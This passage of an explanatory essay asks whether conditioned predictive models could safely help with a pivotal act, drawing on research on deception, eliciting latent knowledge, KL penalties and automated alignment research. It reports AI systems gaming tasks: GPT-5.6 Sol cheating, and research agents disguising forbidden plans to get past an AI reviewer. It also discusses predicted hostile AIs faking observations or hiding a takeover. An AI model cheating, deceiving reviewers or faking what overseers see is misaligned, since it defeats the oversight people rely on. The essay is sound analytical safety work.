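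Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the "camera" also has to be specified. A predictor needs a rule for which sources to predict, and the rule has to cover cases that never came up in training. The general inductor has the simplest rule, since it considers every possible source, but this exposes it to hostile authors in simulated worlds. Ruling those out makes the description longer. A deceptive agent needs no such rule, because it can work out in each case which answer would serve its goal, but it does need some other way to measure its success, such as a count of paperclips. Nobody has measured these description lengths in a real model. The researchers suggest collecting training data in as simple a way as possible to improve the odds of getting a predictor.

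It would be hard to tell after training whether a model is a predictor or a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues want to ask predictors about worlds that don't exist, and people can't check those answers against events, so a deceptive system would have more room to mislead them. The researchers would therefore prefer tools that inspect a model's internals. They think it plausible that predictive training doesn't produce deceptive agents, but they don't claim to know.

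### Predicting people is harder than being one

Even a genuine predictor might not be weak. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that the objective of predicting human writing does not limit a model to roughly human ability. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, as in "10403, 101, 103". Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but to predict what follows "10403", a model has to find the factors, which becomes impractical for very large numbers.

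Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen, and scientific papers report results that surprised the people who obtained them. Writers may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict quickly. The model also scores better if it can predict the mistakes a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can reproduce someone's errors without being as error-prone herself.

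Several commenters accepted that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but some objected to his claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human. People can also get better at their own tasks with no obvious limit, and knowing the best possible score on a task is little help in predicting how well a given system will do. The more modest claim, that the objective rewards improvement beyond human ability, is enough for the argument about safety. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) likewise says that human performance is not an upper bound on what these models can do.

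A predictor might become capable enough to help with a pivotal act, but its designers can't count on it being too weak to be dangerous. They could also underestimate it, because a model that is predicting an ordinary person should give an ordinary answer even if it could have given a much better one. Yudkowsky adds that prediction is so different from being human that it would be surprising if these models thought as people do. If he is right, a model can write exactly what a kind person would write without having a mind anything like that person's.

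### What reinforcement learning changes

Most of these arguments are about base models, and developers usually go on to train those with reinforcement learning, often RLHF with a KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal result of such training is still closely related to the original predictor. If the base model gives answer *x* the probability *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*), and the answer earns a reward *r*(*x*) measured in units of the penalty, the new probability is

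*π*(*x*) = *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0 and 2. After ideal training, the model gives the dull answer about 55% of the time and the helpful one about 45%. The calculation has the same form as updating a belief on evidence. One can therefore see the trained model as a predictor of text, given that the text is good.

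Hubinger and colleagues call the idea that this also describes real systems the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, and consider it "plausible, but uncertain". They describe two ways it could fail. First, a chatbot might begin as a prediction of a very helpful person, and training might then remove everything except that person's ability to pursue goals, since the rest no longer improves the score. Second, the condition might be too complicated. A prompt supplies the condition directly, but reinforcement learning has to store it in the model's parameters, and a deceptive agent with a simple goal might take less space. Mixing in some ordinary pre-training could help with the first problem, because the model would still have to predict everything else. Bereska and Gavves are less hopeful and describe RLHF as creating an agent on top of the simulator.

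Behaviour alone may not show whether a system is an agent pursuing a goal or a predictor. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks this year. An agent that pursues high scores would be expected to do this, but so would a predictor of high-scoring submissions if cheating had earned high scores in training. The two would differ mainly in new situations, where the agent would keep pursuing its goal and the predictor would do whatever its training text made likely.

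### Staying close to a predictor

A KL penalty can serve as a safety measure by keeping a chatbot close to a base model that would almost never do something terrible. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain how this can fail when the base model is itself only a prediction of what trusted people would do.

Suppose the trusted people would never press a certain button, but the base model is uncertain and gives it a 1% chance. The base model is still a very good approximation of them, with an error of only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the base model exactly has zero drift from it, yet presses the button one time in a hundred. The agent's drift from the trusted people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they would never do.

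Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor in a new situation. Some of the programs it considers behave like the trusted people until a certain new event occurs, then switch to pursuing reward. Before the event, these programs predict exactly as well as the ones that never switch, so they get less weight only because they are longer. If the switch adds 30 bits (again an invented figure), they keep about a billionth of the total weight. An agent can then follow the switched behaviour with a total drift of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

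The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it pursues reward. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. A pivotal act would also be unprecedented, and a KL limit is least reliable in such cases.

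To look for the effect in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, was the base model and also wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward the more positive each reply sounded. The network's design prevented the agent from exceeding a fixed drift budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Since each conversation lasted only 256 tokens, short exchanges also left room for more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence and then needed almost none to maintain it. With 10 nats, the agent was only moderately successful.

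With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human teachers than its budget was supposed to allow. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's about 89%. Spreading the same total budget over longer conversations didn't make the silence less frequent, so a low drift per token is falsely reassuring.

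The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behaviour that a predictor hasn't ruled out. However, a silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe, and the evidence comes from six training runs, plus a seventh that the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned well. The experiment also doesn't test part of the theory, because the theorem depends on how short a program for pursuing reward can be, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons.

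Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model. It would keep a set of plausible models of the trusted people and give each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. If three models put the chance of pressing the button at 3%, 1% and zero, the cautious model uses zero. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the set includes the true model, staying close to the cautious model is at least as strict a limit as staying close to the people themselves. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to such a model, and a limit like this could also rule out the unusual actions that a pivotal act needs.

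### A little fine-tuning

People often inferred from the simulator view that reinforcement learning is what makes language models dangerous, so using only a little of it should leave them mostly safe. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, used to argue this and hoped that people could build superhuman helpers that way. He later retracted the argument because it ignored what superhuman usefulness requires. A system that does original research has to choose actions for their results, or it can't recover from unexpected obstacles. Gillen now thinks that a system that can do this is goal-directed, however little reinforcement learning its developers used. Present-day models seemed safe to him because they couldn't yet do such research.

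One commenter replied that a system can be good at pursuing goals without having one fixed goal in every context, and that only a fixed goal is obviously dangerous. Gillen answered that lacking a fixed goal is unstable. Someone who chases every ice cream they see gets less done, and will try to correct this once they notice. He expects a competent research system to come under similar pressure to make its goals consistent, though he admits he doesn't know how strong the pressure would be or how soon it would take effect. The pressure would probably matter little for a model that answers one question and stops. But a pivotal act might require months of work towards one result while rivals try to prevent it, so the system would have far more time and reason to make its goals consistent.

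## How could a predictor be used for a pivotal act?

A predictor that only answers questions would avoid most of the pressure Gillen describes, but its owners would need a pivotal act they could perform by reading its answers and acting on them. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* credits janus with the basic strategy, in which people state a condition and the model returns worlds that satisfy it, with the most likely worlds coming up most often.

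Hubinger and colleagues worked this out in detail in 2023. Their running example is a model that predicts the alignment research people would produce in better circumstances. People in the real world could then use that research.

### Cameras and conditions

Suppose a predictor has learned from the footage of many cameras. To predict what a camera will show next, it needs a picture of the world, including the parts no camera sees, and of how each camera turns the world into images. Given some footage, it works out which histories of the world could have produced it, how likely each one is, and what footage would follow. If *x* is the footage so far, *y* is the footage to come and *w* is a possible history, then roughly

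P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*w* | *x*) P(*y* | *w*),

where the sum runs over all possible histories.

Conditioning means choosing *x*, an observation that may never have happened, and asking the model what would go with it. With a language model, people usually do this in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues have in mind future models that also handle images and video from cameras almost anywhere, including over an alignment researcher's desk.

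The model can infer earlier events from later ones, as well as predict later ones. For example, if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday. To get research from the model, people might show it a researcher starting a project and ask what will be on the same desk a year later. A good prediction has to reflect a year of the researcher's work, even though nobody has given the model a research goal.

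A condition can only be about what the cameras show, which is why Hubinger and colleagues call it an *observation conditional*. People can have the model assume that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is really there. Similarly, they can ask for an alignment paper that appeared in a certain place and that certain people praised, but they can't require the paper to be correct.

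### Asking for a paper that doesn't exist

The simplest way to query a predictor is to give it a document's title. Hubinger and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated text saying that there is no single solution, as a page with this heading probably would. When they added that the document was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, the model generated text that claimed a full solution and outlined it in very general terms. The extra condition had made the model predict a document that claims to solve the problem, which is much easier to write than an actual solution.

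More conditions can help to rule out the wrong kind of document. The figures below are invented.

| What the page might be | Share of pages with this title | Chance that respected researchers have signed an endorsement | Share of endorsed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay that only discusses the problem | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| A joke or a crank theory | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| A real solution | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 73% |

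The endorsement raises the chance of a real solution from one in 1,000 to nearly three in four. But only about one page in 1,450 has such an endorsement, and every further condition makes the imagined world less likely. If the success is unlikely enough, the model may assign a higher probability to its being the work of a deceptive AI than the work of people.

Asking for a paper from the future adds a difficulty, because the model has only seen text from the past. If asked for a forum post from 2050, it may predict a present-day post written as if it were from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues found that another GPT-3.5 model often judged news articles fake when they were dated after 2022, but genuine when the same articles had earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, though. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New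 York in July.

Developers could train a model on documents in order of date, so that it predicts later text from earlier text. They could also label each document with its true date and web address. A query might then start with a label giving the address of a known research forum and a date some years ahead, followed by a paper's title, signed endorsements and newspaper reports about its result. The query could also rule out an April Fools' joke by showing that the paper didn't first appear on 1 April. The developers would have to keep false labels out of the training data, or the model would learn not to rely on labels.

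The model might also recognise that it is being queried, and could then predict how a person would continue the prompt, which is useless. Hiding the query from the model is difficult because some features of real documents are easy to check but very hard to fake. Hubinger and colleagues hope instead that a model can know it is answering a query and still predict what would follow if the observation in the prompt were real. They expect developers to work on this anyway, since a model that only extends prompts has no commercial value.

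The predicted people might also suspect that they are being simulated. In one example, a company asks a model to predict an interview with Bill Gates and uses his answers to run the business. The predicted Gates may notice what his answers are for and conclude that he is being simulated, and it's unclear how he would then behave.

People have to check the paper the model produces as they would a stranger's work, because they don't know whom the model was predicting. Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking for more than the model can produce. They suggest listing conditions from ordinary to very unlikely, measuring how much the answers improve along the list, and stopping when they no longer improve, because less likely conditions would then add danger without any benefit.

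The method also has an upper limit, because the model will attribute an answer to an AI if no conceivable group of humans could have written it. This doesn't necessarily rule out a pivotal act, even on Yudkowsky's premise that humans can't carry one out unaided, since predicted people have advantages over real ones. Like the fifty uploads, they can have decades to work on a problem that real researchers have to solve in months. They also only have to write the answer down, not use it. A model could predict what researchers who survived a nuclear war would write, for example, even though those researchers might be in no position to make AI safe.

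### Five uses for the answers

Hubinger and colleagues suggest five ways to use a predictor to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They call these possible pivotal acts, using the term for anything that lowers the risk substantially. They expect a gradual increase in all five as models improve. The last column of the table applies Arbital's stricter standard.

| Use | Output needed | Who acts on it | Is it pivotal in the strict sense? |
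|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Papers and designs | AI developers | Only if it solves alignment and careless developers adopt it |
| Early warning | A predicted record of the world after the launch of a particular AI | The developers of that AI | No, because it stops one launch |
| Short-range planning | Arguments or actions with good predicted effects over the next few days | The owners and the people they persuade | Only if the result is a lasting halt or a single joint project |
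| New technology | Designs for brain emulation or nanoscale manufacturing | Engineers | Emulation might be, but manufacturing alone is not |
| Making money | Forecasts of inventions outside AI | Investors and whoever they fund | No |

A predictor could help with safety research long before that research amounted to a pivotal act. People could condition a model of one researcher on being well rested and in a good mood, and get many days of that person's best work. This would help with experiments, code and criticism, and would also teach people how to condition models while mistakes still do little harm. Until it produced a full solution, though, this work would only add to other safety efforts.

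The early warning relies on bad predictions being more trustworthy than good ones. If the model predicts that the world will look wonderful after the launch of an AGI, people can't trust the prediction, because an AGI that had taken over might be faking what they see. A prediction that the world will be in ruins is probably trustworthy, since an AGI hiding its takeover would have no reason to make things look bad. The test would miss any AGI capable of faking good camera footage. It also wouldn't stop a developer who doesn't run the test or ignores the result.

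Short-range planning deals most directly with rival developers. The owners could have the model predict how people would respond to many arguments, and use the best ones to persuade rivals to slow down, postpone a launch or join forces. Hubinger and colleagues think predictions a few days to a week ahead might be safe enough for this, though still quite risky. They add that the owners should first make sure their claims are true, because the model will also find persuasive arguments for false ones. Weaker models would come longer before any superintelligence, so the owners might safely use them to look further ahead and compare policies for delaying AGI.

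As with STEM AI, it isn't clear how new technology would help. Nanoscale manufacturing could give the leader the computing power for a stronger predictor, but nobody knows how to align a predictor of unlimited ability. Money could pay for safety research or hire people away from capabilities work, but it is an ordinary card in Arbital's analogy, so making money would not be a pivotal act.

All five uses could be undermined by other people using the same kind of model. Hubinger and colleagues expect rivals to copy the leader's training method because trying a different one is expensive, but asking the model a different question is easy. A terrorist group could ask for the design of a virus from a world in which a pandemic had prevented AGI. Even a member of the leader's careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity and receive a manipulative answer. The leader would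 therefore have to do something transformative quickly while controlling every query its own staff made. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with the approach.

### Why not let the predictor choose the plan?

A simpler approach would be to have the model predict the results of many plans and carry out the best. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the danger with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show for each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose footage rates best.

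Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one plan in 1,000 keeps thieves out and gives a 99% chance that the camera will show the diamond in place. One plan in a million puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, which gives a 99.99% chance. A search through 1,000 plans will almost never find this trick, but a search through ten million almost certainly will, and it will rank the trick above every plan that keeps thieves out. The predictor has made no mistake, because the camera will show what it forecast. Nobody gave the predictor a goal, and the danger comes entirely from searching for the plan with the highest predicted chance.

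Adding cameras helps only until the search finds a way to fool them all. Sending a person to look isn't reliable either, since a capable enough AI could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. Christiano and colleagues would rather extract information about what really happens from the predictor itself. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after tampering, it must represent the tampering somewhere.

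"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers training a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People can train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Unfortunately, a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would believe after watching the camera footage does as well in those cases as an honest one, and it fails when tampering with the camera fools people. In 2021 the researchers had found counterexamples to every training method they had proposed, though they were optimistic about finding one that worked.

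The uses that Hubinger and colleagues propose are meant to work even if this problem stays unsolved. In most of them, the predictor predicts what people would write, and readers make the decisions. But owners could easily slip into using it to choose plans. If they ask for the consequences of one plan after another and keep the one that looks best, they are doing the SmartVault's search by hand. For a pivotal act, the footage would have to cover the whole world for years, so there would be far more ways to fool the cameras than in a vault. This is a good reason to limit such planning to a few days, but few pivotal acts could be judged that soon.

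Paul Christiano's *indirect normativity* and Tamsin Leake's QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) also rely on what people would conclude, but use it to define a goal. Christiano suggested in 2012 that an AI could maximise whatever a person would settle on after an extremely long deliberation in ideal conditions. In QACI, a real person receives a block of data as a question and has a fixed interval to write an answer. A mathematical definition then picks out what they would have answered to a different question, and a chain of such answers can extend the deliberation almost indefinitely. The AI acts on its best guess about where the deliberation would lead, and any error in the definition becomes the goal of a powerful maximiser. A plain predictor makes a similar guess but only produces text, so people can decide what to do with it and throw away a bad paper.

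### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems already do some alignment research, but they are trained agents, not pure predictors. Their results therefore provide evidence about how useful research done by AI could be, but little evidence about whether conditioning a predictor is safe.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that people should try very hard to automate alignment research. He proposes aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. It is probably much easier, and the resulting AI would speed up the remaining work.

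He thinks success depends on whether people can tell good research from bad, and distinguishes three cases. Sometimes a number measures progress, such as how often a model deceives its users. In ordinary empirical science, people must interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as judging an alignment strategy that nobody can yet test, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of settling such questions.

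Automated alignment research has gone well when a number can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

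A method's score combined three to five benchmarks and fell to zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults they covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

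In an early trial closer to how developers might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covers only faults that people already know how to look for.

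The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The original authors rejected both results, scoring one a 2 and the other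 a 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded mostly by adding caveats.

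Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. However, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the difference probably comes mainly from the task. An agent can try 150 methods if each gets a reliable score, but it has no score to show when a research question needs a fresh start. This makes Carlsmith's hopes for empirical research look somewhat premature. But he was mainly worried about work that people can't judge, and the graders had no trouble recognising the bad papers.

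In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Even without sabotage by any agent, these errors could leave developers wrongly confident that their next system was safe. A paper predicted by a conditioned model would carry the same risk, since its readers would have the same difficulty judging it.

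Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the tools for judging the rest, such as methods for inspecting a model's internals. If an AI might be deceptive, he would use it only temporarily, if at all, and only for work that people can check thoroughly. He also mentions an approach close to conditioning, which is to train an AI to imitate a top researcher so faithfully that people could trust it even where they can't check its work. It is an open question whether that is possible, and there may be too little of any one researcher's writing to learn from. Even a successful alignment MVP would need time to do its work, so he thinks developers would still have to hold back on building more capable systems in the meantime.

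## What if the predictor is predicting a dangerous AI?

Imitating a trusted researcher helps only if the model keeps imitating that researcher. A plain predictor outputs the most likely continuation of the prompt, whoever would have written it. If the most likely author of a brilliant alignment paper is a hostile AI, an accurate prediction of the paper will be what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this danger at greater length than any other.

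Asking a predictor for better work makes it more likely to predict something an AI wrote. In chess, for example, anyone who came across an exceptionally strong game in 1990 could assume that exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. The same happens to proofs, programs and research papers as AIs improve.

Even GPT-3.5 showed a hint of this. Given the heading "The future of AI", it generated a bland article and ended by crediting "an AI writer". When the researchers instead asked for the author straight after the heading, it named somebody called Sophia. The article may have made an AI author seem more likely, though the model's fine-tuning may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

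### How the odds move

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor gives a 30% chance that the author of a typical future research paper is an AI. People then ask for a paper so good that an AI author is ten times as likely as a human one to have produced it. By Bayes' rule,

P(AI author | quality) = (0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 81%.

If one in five such AIs is hostile, about 16% of the answers come from a hostile one. The table shows the effect of making the request more ambitious. The last two columns start from a 1% chance that the author is an AI, as if people had asked about a world with very few capable AIs.

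| How much likelier an AI is to produce such work | AI author, starting from 30% | Hostile author | AI author, starting from 1% | Hostile author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 81% | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| 100 times | 98% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 99.8% | 20% | 91% | 18% |

Having few AIs in the world makes ordinary requests much safer but barely reduces the risk of the most ambitious ones, and a pivotal act probably requires an ambitious request. The risk levels off at 20% only because the example fixes the share of hostile AIs. A hostile AI that wants to manipulate people has an extra reason to publish exactly the paper they would ask for. If this makes it five times as likely as a harmless AI to publish that paper, the risk levels off at 56% instead.

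This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that person's advice, even though they have only human abilities. The predictor could also start predicting a hostile superintelligence before one exists or appears in its training data, because it only needs to give some probability to one existing.

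The one-in-five figure is the predictor's estimate of how often AI alignment fails. If that estimate is close to zero, predictions of the future are fairly safe, but the future was probably going to be fairly safe anyway. If it is high, people badly need help but can't trust the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning doesn't reduce the overall risk of catastrophe unless somebody finds a way around this problem.

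That conclusion is so strong partly because they mostly assume that reading even one prediction of a hostile superintelligence's answer is fatal. This assumption is cautious, because a model weaker than the superintelligence could only guess at its answer, and a bad guess might be harmless or easy to spot. But it's hard to see how anyone could test that safely.

### Asking about a world without advanced AI

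An obvious remedy is to describe a world in which nobody could have built a dangerous AI. The prompt might include news reports of a disaster that destroyed the chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare or a long collapse in AI investment. These events have to be fairly plausible to the predictor and bad for AI progress, but they needn't be desirable.

However, the prompt can supply only observations, and an AI that already exists could fake those. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence is already at work and would arrange whatever the prompt describes. If the prompt describes something that had a one-in-ten chance of happening without the AI, the AI accounts for about 1% of the cases in which people would observe it. If that chance was one in 1,000, the AI accounts for half of the cases, and if it was one in 100,000, the AI accounts for 99%.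 So the chance that such an AI exists today limits how unusual a request can safely be, however well people describe the disaster.

People may not know what probabilities the predictor assigns to events. A model might have learned enough about international politics to assign nuclear war a far lower probability than its users do, so a prompt they thought moderate would be extreme. They could ask the model beforehand how likely various future events are, but this is harder if the prompt describes a different version of the present.

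Developers could reduce the chance of a hidden AI by training the model only on older text and asking about the years just after that text ends. But leaving out recent data would make the model less useful. If they instead train on everything and ask about a disaster in 2020, the training data will already show that no such disaster happened. The model might then treat the prompt as fiction, or as evidence that somebody had tampered with the records.

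Another option is to allow AIs in the imagined world but make them likely to be safe, for instance by including reports in the prompt that every major laboratory has adopted a particular alignment method. This requires people to already know of a method that would work, in which case they could use it themselves. The imagined world could still have other advantages, such as better cooperation between laboratories, but adding each one makes the prompt less likely. Hubinger and colleagues see this option mainly as a backstop in case the other precautions don't rule out an AI author.

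### Asking for less

Asking for less ambitious work keeps people in the upper rows of the table. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning could safely achieve anything that a group of very capable people could do in ideal conditions over, say, five years. They also hope this would be enough to align the next generation of models, which would then need some other method. Nobody knows whether a pivotal act needs more capability than that.

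Shorter time spans also help, because they leave less time for somebody to build a dangerous AI in the predicted world. But a complete solution to alignment is much less likely to appear within a month than within ten years, so people who ask for the same result in less time lose some or all of that benefit.

They could instead split the research into many small questions and predict a short period for each. If each answer independently has a 16% chance of coming from a hostile AI, ten answers have an 83% chance of including at least one that does. But if the predictor already has enough evidence to be sure whether its AIs are hostile, either all the answers come from hostile AIs or none do, so ten are no riskier than one. A majority vote among similar answers could help, but only if the hostile ones do no harm before the vote.

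The small questions also can't freely build on each other's answers. If people put a year's worth of predicted research into the next prompt, the prompt describes a world where a year's work appeared overnight. The most likely explanation is that an AI did it. This rules out most schemes for assembling a long project from short predictions, and a pivotal act seems to need a long project.

### Checking the author

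People could also try to find out whom the model is predicting by asking it to continue the paper with a byline, or by conditioning it on footage of a person typing at a desk. But a byline is only another observation, and a hostile AI could sign with a human name. It could also persuade a real person to type the paper.

The same problem affects attempts to remove AI-written text from the training data. A model that has never seen such text might learn to predict only human authors, even with evidence that AIs exist. But if the filter misses some AI text, training no longer favours this rule. Even a perfect filter would let through text that an AI had persuaded people to write.

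People could ignore the question of authorship and accept only answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. That would turn the predictor into a theorem-proving oracle, whose main weakness is that hardly anything people want from a powerful AI takes that form. Or they could ask the predictor how to condition it safely. People are more likely to solve that problem than alignment as a whole, so an answer is more likely to have a human author, but users would still need some reason to trust it. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists.

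All these remedies lower the risk for moderate requests. We could only be sure who wrote a predicted text by extracting what the predictor represents about the world behind its observations, which is the unsolved problem in the SmartVault example.

### Authors outside the world

A more speculative worry is that the dangerous author might not be in our world. It concerns predictors that use a universal prior, which favours shorter programs. The best-known universal prior is the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* credits the argument to Paul Christiano, who set it out in 2016.

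Suppose such a predictor has to forecast what a camera will record. The straightforward program describes the laws of physics, then specifies where the camera is and how it turns light into data. The second part may be long, because nothing in physics singles out this camera. A rival program describes another universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve and decide to influence worlds like ours. They work out which forecasts people will rely on for important decisions and produce matching data. The rival program doesn't have to specify the camera's location in full, because the beings pick the camera out by its importance.

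Suppose, with invented numbers, that each program needs 500 bits to specify its laws. The straightforward program needs another 300 to locate the camera, and the rival needs another 250 to identify the beings' output and select this camera from everything that interests them. The rival is then 50 bits shorter, so it gets about a million billion times as much weight. If it were 50 bits longer, it would get about a million-billionth as much. Nobody can estimate these lengths well enough to say which program is shorter.

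*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of question the beings might wait for before giving a false answer. A person goes into a sealed room to think for a year. At the start of that year, people outside ask the predictor what the person will write at the end, and they act on the answer long before anyone can check it.

Some critics deny that programs of this kind would have most of the weight. The beings would need a reason to spend resources on influencing a world they can never visit, and groups with different aims might push the same forecast in different directions. Program lengths also depend on the programming language used to measure them, which could easily make a difference of 50 bits. Most importantly, nobody can compute the universal prior, so no real system uses it. A neural network with limited compute can't simulate whole universes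 to predict what a camera will record, and the argument has little bearing on today's language models, though it may matter more for future systems that search very widely for explanations of their data.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a related possibility that doesn't involve another universe. A predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that its training data come from a simulation, perhaps one run by a future AI to influence its answers. It could then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the world. Unlikely prompts make this worse, because a remarkable coincidence is easier to arrange in a simulation.

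Conditioning can't remove the problem, since a simulation could contain anything a prompt describes. Asking about the past doesn't help either. A predictor might never represent the possibility of a simulation, because it doesn't need to in order to predict training data well, but a system that searches broadly for explanations would include it as a side effect. A predictor with fixed, physical "cameras" would avoid this, but Hubinger and colleagues think people would have to inspect a predictor's internals to be confident that it was this kind.

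### Does text about dangerous AI make models dangerous?

These arguments concern predictors far more capable than any that exist, but researchers can test one part of them. A model trained on many stories about treacherous AIs might, when told that it is an AI, predict treachery and act accordingly. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) called for experiments on this effect and on possible remedies.

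Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text, another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two more on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

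The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question, but didn't cover the rest. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

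| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, whereas the bad ones had a small effect that didn't. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 51% may mostly show that the model is weak and has no clear preference. The result for the good examples is harder to dismiss, but the test consists of short multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each model only once.

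### What later training does

Developers don't release models in this raw state. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than stories on the internet. It cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents describing it as a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more, but nearly all the effect disappeared after any later training that addressed its behaviour.

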